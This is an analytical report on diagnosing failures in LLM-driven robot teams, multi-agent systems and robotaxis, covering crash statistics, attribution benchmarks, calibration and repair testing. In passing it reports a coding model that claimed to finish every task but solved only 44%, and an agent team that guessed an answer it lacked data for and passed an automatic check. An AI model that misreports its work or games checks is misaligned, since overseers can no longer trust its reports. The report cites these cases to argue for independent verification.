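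A crash record is also weak evidence of how the cars will perform in new conditions. Waymo's figures exclude motorways, and none of its five cities gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in future locations. Even in Austin, which their study included, the cars had driven only about 555,000 miles, and two crashes were enough to put Waymo's rate 3% above the human one.

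Another problem is that cars running the same software share its faults, so their failures are not independent. A person who misunderstands the law on school buses affects one car, but Waymo's recall covered 3,067. A rare condition that affects an entire city could cause many failures in a day. The $3/n$ rule assumes independent trials, so it would make such a fleet look safer than the evidence justifies.

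Diagnosis can reveal a shared fault after a single incident. But it can't find failures that haven't happened unless engineers think of them and test for them. Cruise could have explained every earlier crash correctly without discovering that a car might drag someone it had hit.

Diagnosis also doesn't measure how often a system fails. A company could explain all 40 of its crashes even if its cars crashed twice as often as human drivers.

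### Do old miles count after an update?

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse. This is reasonable for estimating how many injuries the service has prevented so far, but it doesn't show that the latest version is safe. The August 2025 release that caused the school-bus fault came after Waymo had driven more than 56.7 million miles with a good crash record.

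A large fleet can rebuild part of its safety evidence quickly. Waymo's figures through March 2026 imply 3 serious crashes, compared with 50 expected for human drivers, and its figures through June imply 3 compared with 58. If Waymo did not correct the earlier data in the meantime, its cars drove 50.7 million miles in those three months without a serious crash, while human drivers would have had about eight. That quarter alone is strong evidence that the cars were still safer than human drivers, although Waymo may have used several software versions during it.

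It is much harder to show that a new version is no worse than the old one. Waymo has had about one serious crash per 90 million miles. If an update doubled that rate, Waymo would have one every 45 million miles, or about every 11 weeks at its stated pace of over four million miles a week. The company might release another version before the first serious crash. A doubling of all injury crashes would probably show up in about a month, because those are far more common.

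An operator could give old evidence partial weight. If a robot team completed $n_{\text{old}}$ carries without a drop before an update and $n_{\text{new}}$ after it, the upper bound on its drop rate would be roughly

$$\frac{3}{n_{\text{new}} + w\,n_{\text{old}}},$$

where $w$ is between 0 and 1. With 6,000 old carries and 300 new ones, the bound is one drop in 2,100 if $w=1$ and one in 100 if $w=0$. The count of drops can't determine $w$. The operator needs to know what changed and whether the change affects carrying, which requires some understanding of how the system works.

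One way to test this is to give both versions the same recorded situations and compare their decisions. The new version can fail where the old one would have succeeded only if the two act differently, so

$$P(\text{new fails}) \le P(\text{old fails}) + P(\text{versions act differently}).$$

The old version's 6,000 clean carries limit its failure rate to 0.05%. If both versions make the same decisions in 3,000 representative situations, their decisions differ at most 0.1% of the time. The new version's failure rate is then at most 0.15%, a limit that would otherwise take 2,000 new clean carries to establish. Each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, so their sum has at least 90%. If the decisions differ in 5% of situations, the old record is of little use until someone works out whether those differences matter.

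With LLM agents, many differences between versions may come from random sampling, so the operator should also compare repeated runs of the old version. Changing the model can have a large effect. In the simulated households, for example, the same leader rule helped one model and hindered another.

### Results and explanations together

Waymo takes a position between relying on results and insisting on explanations. It judges whether its cars are "safe enough" before each release, through its internal safety process and safety case, and afterwards uses its crash record to check whether the process works. The company says that the record doesn't itself establish whether the cars are safe enough. The approach in the UL 4600 standard is similar.

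*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) supports part of this view. It distinguishes reports of individual events from studies that relate events to miles driven, and argues that more data help only if they reduce uncertainty about the claim being tested. Data from another million miles would do little to explain why the remote assistance worker answered "No" in Austin, and interviewing the worker wouldn't help much in establishing whether Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers.

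This division of labour is sensible, but for each new release it relies mostly on evidence that Waymo produces and judges itself. Outsiders can recalculate the crash rates from public data, but only after the cars have been on the road. The record is therefore more useful for checking Waymo's process over several years than for protecting against a bad new release.

Robot teams directed by LLMs have no comparable record. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues ran two trials on real hardware, and even two perfect trials would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the $3/n$ approximation doesn't work for so few trials.) If a warehouse team makes 100 carries a day, its operator would need 30,000 carries without a drop, or 300 days, to show that the team drops fewer than one box in 10,000. If the model changes every 30 days and old evidence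 doesn't count, each version can complete only 3,000 carries, so the operator could never show a rate below one in 1,000.

Counting outcomes may be enough for cheap, common failures. An operator who loses a few euros when a box falls can count drops for a month and decide whether the robots are worth keeping. For a failure that could kill someone, the count will be too small to support a decision before the next update. The operator then has to rely on physical limits, tests with planted faults, and explanations of past failures, and may need years of results to find out that one of those explanations was wrong.

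## What the cases share, and what reliable diagnosis needs

An operator who relies on explanations of past failures needs to know how far to trust them. The cases differ in who or what could be at fault, what evidence existed, and how a diagnosis could be checked.

| Case | Who or what could be at fault | Record | Basis for the true cause | Accuracy of diagnosis | Decision at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
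| Who&When software teams | Agents | What each agent wrote | Experts read the logs | Right step in about half of short logs and just over a third of long ones | Which agent to repair |
| RehabTeam | Three agents, robot, patient, parent, communication channels | Session text and synthetic patient data | Researchers planted the faults | 69% of single faults, 38% of pairs | Whether to change a child's therapy |
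| Household robots (MECoBench, DynaHMRC) | Agents, messages, coordination rules | Messages and simulator data | None established | Not measured | Which coordination rule to use |
| Mobile manipulation in a kitchen | Planner, navigation, arm control | Video, plans, exact object positions | Reviewers checked the simulator's record | Not measured; three reviewers agreed on 26 of 30 runs | Which part to improve first |
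| RoboBench | Planning or execution | Images and text | Planted planning errors; expert labels for execution errors | 81% for planning, 44% for execution | None; it tests models |
| CoLMDriver and CoLMIN | Cars' models, critic, planner, controller, radio link | Simulator logs | None established | Not measured | None yet; simulation only |
| Waymo and school buses | Software, remote worker, operating rule | Vehicle data that Waymo holds | Waymo's own analysis; federal investigations still open | Unknown; violations continued after the repair | Recall, and whether to restrict the service |
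| Cruise, October 2023 | Software, map, remote assistance, another driver | Video and sensor data | Analysis by a consultancy that Cruise hired | Unknown | Whether the cars could keep operating |

Researchers have measured diagnostic accuracy only where a wrong diagnosis harms nobody. No one has published an error rate for the robotaxi case, where a diagnosis helped determine whether cars stayed on the road.

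Measuring the accuracy of a diagnostic method requires failures with known causes, and the easiest way to get them is to inject faults. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports telltale cues in Who&When Pro. On another dataset, AFTraj, a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, but only because its better results on planted errors offset its worse results on natural ones. An operator should therefore test a diagnostic method on both kinds of error and report the results separately.

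The gaps in the table suggest six requirements for a reliable diagnosis: a complete and synchronised record, a list of possible causes that includes hardware and people, the option to name several causes, independence from the system under investigation, a stated level of confidence with the option to give no diagnosis, and a test of the repair.

### Records, suspects and independence

A readable log may still lack the information needed to test a diagnosis. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, wanted to replay the Who&When failures, but the agents' messages alone weren't enough, so they had to collect new failures and save the system's state at every step. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, recorded every request to a model or tool, every response, and their order. Their software feeds the recorded responses back to the agents up to a chosen step, then lets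 them continue live.

This reproduced the original failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for a rerun from the start. Some of the remaining attempts failed because of conditions outside the system. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered the original request but rejected the repeat. A robot's record would also have to include sensor readings, synchronised times and the condition of worn parts, and software cannot recreate physical wear, such as a worn gripper pad, in a replay.

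The record has to cover every component, including those that seemed to work. Luo and colleagues found that, among decisive errors that consisted of a wrong decision, 65.3% in LongRCA and 36.8% in the hand-crafted Who&When logs came from an agent other than the one that gave the final output.

A diagnosis can be impossible to test when the method considers too few possible causes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues could edit only the messages from the agent in charge. Some of their edits had no effect because the web-browsing agent couldn't jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files properly. After the researchers improved those tools, edited messages fixed three previously inconclusive runs. Rewriting Robot A's instructions would likewise fail to fix a problem caused by worn gripper pads. A diagnostic method should also allow for a cause that isn't on its list.

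Some apparent diagnostic mistakes would disappear if labels could name more than one cause. Ma, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 29 Who&When labels and found 14 uncertain. In nine of those cases, the agents had tried several strategies, each with its own possible error. In the other five, the fault lay between two agents. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

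*DCFA* deals with joint causes by choosing the error whose correction would reduce the failure most. That doesn't help with the box that two robots gripped too weakly, since neither correction alone would save it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses Shapley values instead. The program has the agent decide a step again, many times, and measures how often the run still fails. In a synthetic test, a run failed only if two steps both went wrong. The paper's figures imply that each step went wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, so redrawing both would prevent

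$$1 - 0.3^2 = 91\%$$

of the failures. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of that total.

Redrawing one step at a time is misleading here. Redrawing the first step appears to prevent 91% of failures, but it also changes every later step, including the second. Redrawing only the second step prevents 70%, so the two effects add up to 161%. Shah tested the method on artificial cases with known causes and excluded tools with real side effects, so a robot team could use it only in a simulator.

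Independence matters because a system's own account of its work can be badly wrong. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) cites a test in which one model submitted work in every trial, but an outside check found it had solved only 44% of the tasks. Jarmak recommends accepting a task as complete only on independently observed evidence. For robots, this means the judge should use a different model from the agents, and some evidence should come from sensors the agents don't control. Where the public is at risk, people who aren't paid by the operator should also be able to examine the original data.

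### Calibration and the option to abstain

A diagnostic method is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the diagnoses to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. For every level of confidence $c$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

A calibrated method can still be unhelpful. If it is right 55% of the time and reports 55% confidence in every case, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which diagnoses to check. To abstain usefully, a method must also assign higher confidence to its correct diagnoses than to its wrong ones.

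Searches found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compared a failure-attribution method's stated confidence with its accuracy. The confidence intervals in Shah's program measure only how much an estimated effect might change with more replays.

*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its method returns a range of steps instead of a single step. A language model first scores how likely each step is to contain the error. The method then uses past failures whose faulty step is known to set a cut-off that keeps the faulty step at least 80% of the time, or at another rate the user chooses. It applies the same cut-off to new failures.

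The guarantee held in their tests, but the ranges were wide. On Who&When, the best version that returns consecutive steps ruled out only 31% of a log on average, which would leave an engineer about 35 steps to read in a 50-step log. That version removes steps from the end, which works well on Who&When because errors there tend to come early. Deleting 20% of the steps at random would also keep the true step 80% of the time, and the version that ignored the order of steps did no better than that. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by late-2026 standards, so newer models might narrow the ranges considerably. On some synthetic maths failures, a small model trained for the task ruled out up to 82% of the steps.

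The 80% guarantee is also an average over many failures, so the chance that a given range is right may be higher or lower. It assumes that each failure has a single decisive error and that new failures resemble the old ones. A new model or a different gripper could make the second assumption false.

Researchers have made more progress on predicting failure than on explaining it. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent in a text-based simulated household to state its confidence that the current run would succeed. The average gap between confidence and outcome fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. A robot could use such a signal to stop and ask for help, though the signal wouldn't identify the fault. This training is comparatively easy because each run shows whether the prediction was right, whereas training an attribution method requires someone to establish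 the cause first.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives a method for choosing when a model should abstain. The user sets an acceptable error rate. On questions with known answers, the method estimates how often the model is wrong above each confidence cut-off and adds a margin for chance. It then picks the cut-off that allows the most answers while keeping the error rate acceptable. The paper applies the method to question answering, but an operator could use it to set a cut-off for diagnoses, using failures whose causes are already known.

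That would require a fair number of them. To check within 10 percentage points that diagnoses with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, an operator would need about

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.1^2} \approx 61$$

failures at that confidence level, all with known causes.

### Testing a diagnosis by making the repair

Another way to test a diagnosis is to make the repair it implies and see whether the failure disappears. In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this for 50 failed Who&When runs. Their method builds a graph of which agents depended on which, then estimates how much the result would have improved if each agent or step had worked properly. It found the right step in 36.2% of the algorithm-generated logs and 18.2% of the hand-crafted ones.

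For each of the 50 failures, GPT-4o used the diagnosis to rewrite the faulty step, for example by changing "search for Oscar-winning films" to "search for 2023 Oscar-winning films". The team then continued from that step. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 18.3% after a random change and 15.4% with no repair. The paper doesn't explain how failed runs could have a 15.4% success rate without a repair, but the researchers may have simply rerun them.

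The diagnosis probably helped, but the comparison doesn't show how much. If each run counts once, the 95% interval for the advantage over a random change is roughly 2 to 37 percentage points. The two repairs differed in quality as well as location. In a fairer control, GPT-4o would write an equally careful repair for a step that the diagnosis had ruled out as the cause.

Luan and colleagues ran a larger test on 536 failures from three agent systems. Their own method looks for symptoms such as repeated actions or a broken instruction, returns to the suspicious step, and tells the agent what to correct.

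| Repair | Attempts allowed | Failures rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Change the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Change a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Start again with advice from a critic | 3 | 3.7% |
| Start again after reviewing the failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Start again with no guidance | 3 | 6.9% |
| Change the suspicious step | 1 | 20.1% |

The targeted repair did best even though it had only one attempt. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from that of better advice.

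Ma, Zhang and colleagues used repairs to test diagnoses. They replayed each edited run three times and counted a diagnosis as validated if at least two replays succeeded. They counted it as refuted if the agents followed the edit but made little or no progress. Across 234 edits on three sets of research tasks, they validated 21% of the diagnoses, partly validated 7% and refuted 20%. The other 53% were inconclusive, often because the agents hadn't carried out the edit, so a failed repair doesn't always refute a diagnosis.

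A successful repair does not prove a diagnosis either, because the run might have succeeded anyway. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 39 of them failed at least once, even with the model's randomness set to its minimum. Unchanged runs can also go from failure to success. A run with a 15% chance of succeeding without a repair would pass the two-out-of-three test by luck about 6% of the time.

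A repaired run can also succeed for the wrong reason. One team of agents had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but couldn't retrieve the weather data. On a rerun, it still lacked the data but guessed 30%, and the automatic check accepted the answer.

More than one repair may fix the same failure. In the hotel example, correcting either the searcher or the checker would have produced the right answer. In the warehouse, an accurate scale could keep heavy boxes from being dropped while the worn pads went unnoticed.

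Suppose a repair rescues a run 60% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. For a method that is right 55% of the time, one rescue raises the probability that the diagnosis is right to

$$\frac{0.55 \times 0.6}{0.55 \times 0.6 + 0.45 \times 0.2} \approx 79\%.$$

Three rescues in three replays would raise it to 97% only if wrong repairs succeed by luck. A repair that bypasses the real fault may work every time, so repeating the replay won't show that the repair is wrong.

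A stronger test would compare the diagnosed repair with a rerun with nothing changed and with an equally careful repair to a different part of the system. If the diagnosed repair worked, the investigator would then undo it to see whether the failure returned. This is easy with gripper pads, because the investigator can fit new ones, repeat the carry, and then put the old ones back. The investigator should use a replaceable box and keep people away. If the case involves other cars that react, the comparison should be run in a simulator.

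### What abstaining would save

In this invented example, a warehouse has 100 robot failures, each with one fault. A program that always names a cause is right 55% of the time. Another version names a cause in only half of the cases and is right in 80% of those. A person takes an hour to diagnose a failure and is right 90% of the time. The warehouse acts on every diagnosis, so a wrong one leads to a wrong repair and leaves the real fault in place.

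| Arrangement | Correct repairs | Wrong repairs | Missed faults | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program answers every case | 55 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Program abstains on half; nobody reviews them | 40 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| Program abstains on half; a person reviews them | 85 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| Person takes a random half; program answers the rest | 72.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 50 |
| Person reviews every case | 90 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

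Abstaining without a reviewer prevents 35 wrong repairs but leaves 15 more faults unrepaired. This is worthwhile only if a wrong repair does more than about 43% as much harm as a correct repair does good. A wrong repair could do that much harm if it takes a robot out of service for a day or convinces staff that the problem is solved.

The main benefit comes from sending the uncertain cases to a person. With the same 50 hours of work, this finds 12.5 more faults than sending cases at random. If both versions use the same underlying program, that program would have been right in only 30% of the cases on which it abstained, so human help is most useful there.

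The result also depends on the person's accuracy. If they were right only 70% of the time, having them review every case would produce 30 wrong repairs, compared with 25 if the program handled the cases it was confident about.

### How accurate must a diagnosis be?

No accepted threshold is known for any of these decisions. The figures below are proposals based on what a mistake would cost.

Engineers who want to decide which component to improve first can use a method that is right 55% of the time, provided they know its pattern of errors. With four agents and evenly spread errors, as in the earlier Who&When example, an agent that caused a share $p$ of the failures receives a share $0.55p + 0.15(1-p)$ of the blame, so its true share is

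$$p = \frac{\text{share of blame} - 0.15}{0.40}.$$

An agent that receives 31% of the blame, for instance, caused about 40% of the failures. If the method assigns too much blame to certain agents, engineers can measure the bias with planted faults and correct for it in a similar way. A mistake here wastes some of the engineers' time, and they may notice it in the next round of failures.

Restarting a robot requires confidence in one particular diagnosis. Let $c$ be the probability that the diagnosis is right and the repair works. If not, the fault recurs in a share $q$ of the next $N$ carries, and each recurrence costs $H$. A proper test of the repair costs $D$, including the delay, and would reveal any mistake. Going ahead without the test is worthwhile on average if

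$$c > 1 - \frac{D}{NqH}.$$

| Decision | Carries before the next check | Recurrence if the diagnosis is wrong | Cost of a drop | Cost of testing first | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A finishes its shift with ordinary boxes | 50 | 1 in 500 | €200 | €40 | None |
| Robot A tries an identical heavy box again | 1 | Certain | €200 | €40 | 80% |
| Fifty robots work for 30 days | 150,000 | 1 in 500 | €200 | €3,000 | 95% |

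Robot A can finish its shift whatever the diagnosis, because an unrepaired fault would cost only €20 on average. The same diagnosis would have to be much more certain to justify running 50 robots for a month.

Possible injuries raise the required confidence further. If one drop in 1,000 caused an injury valued at €1 million, the average drop would cost €1,200 and the fleet decision would need 99.2% confidence. Many people would refuse to put a price on an injury, but even by this calculation, no published attribution method comes close to the required confidence. The operator should therefore test the repair and use fences or lower speeds to limit the harm from a wrong diagnosis.

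Approving a fleet also requires tests with planted faults and a record of results, because a diagnosis covers only faults that have already appeared.

Jarmak proposes giving a coding agent more authority one type of action at a time, without counting evidence from one type towards another. The same rule would suit a diagnostic program. If it has correctly diagnosed 60 empty grasps, the operator might let it restart robots after an empty grasp, while a person still decides what to do after a collision.
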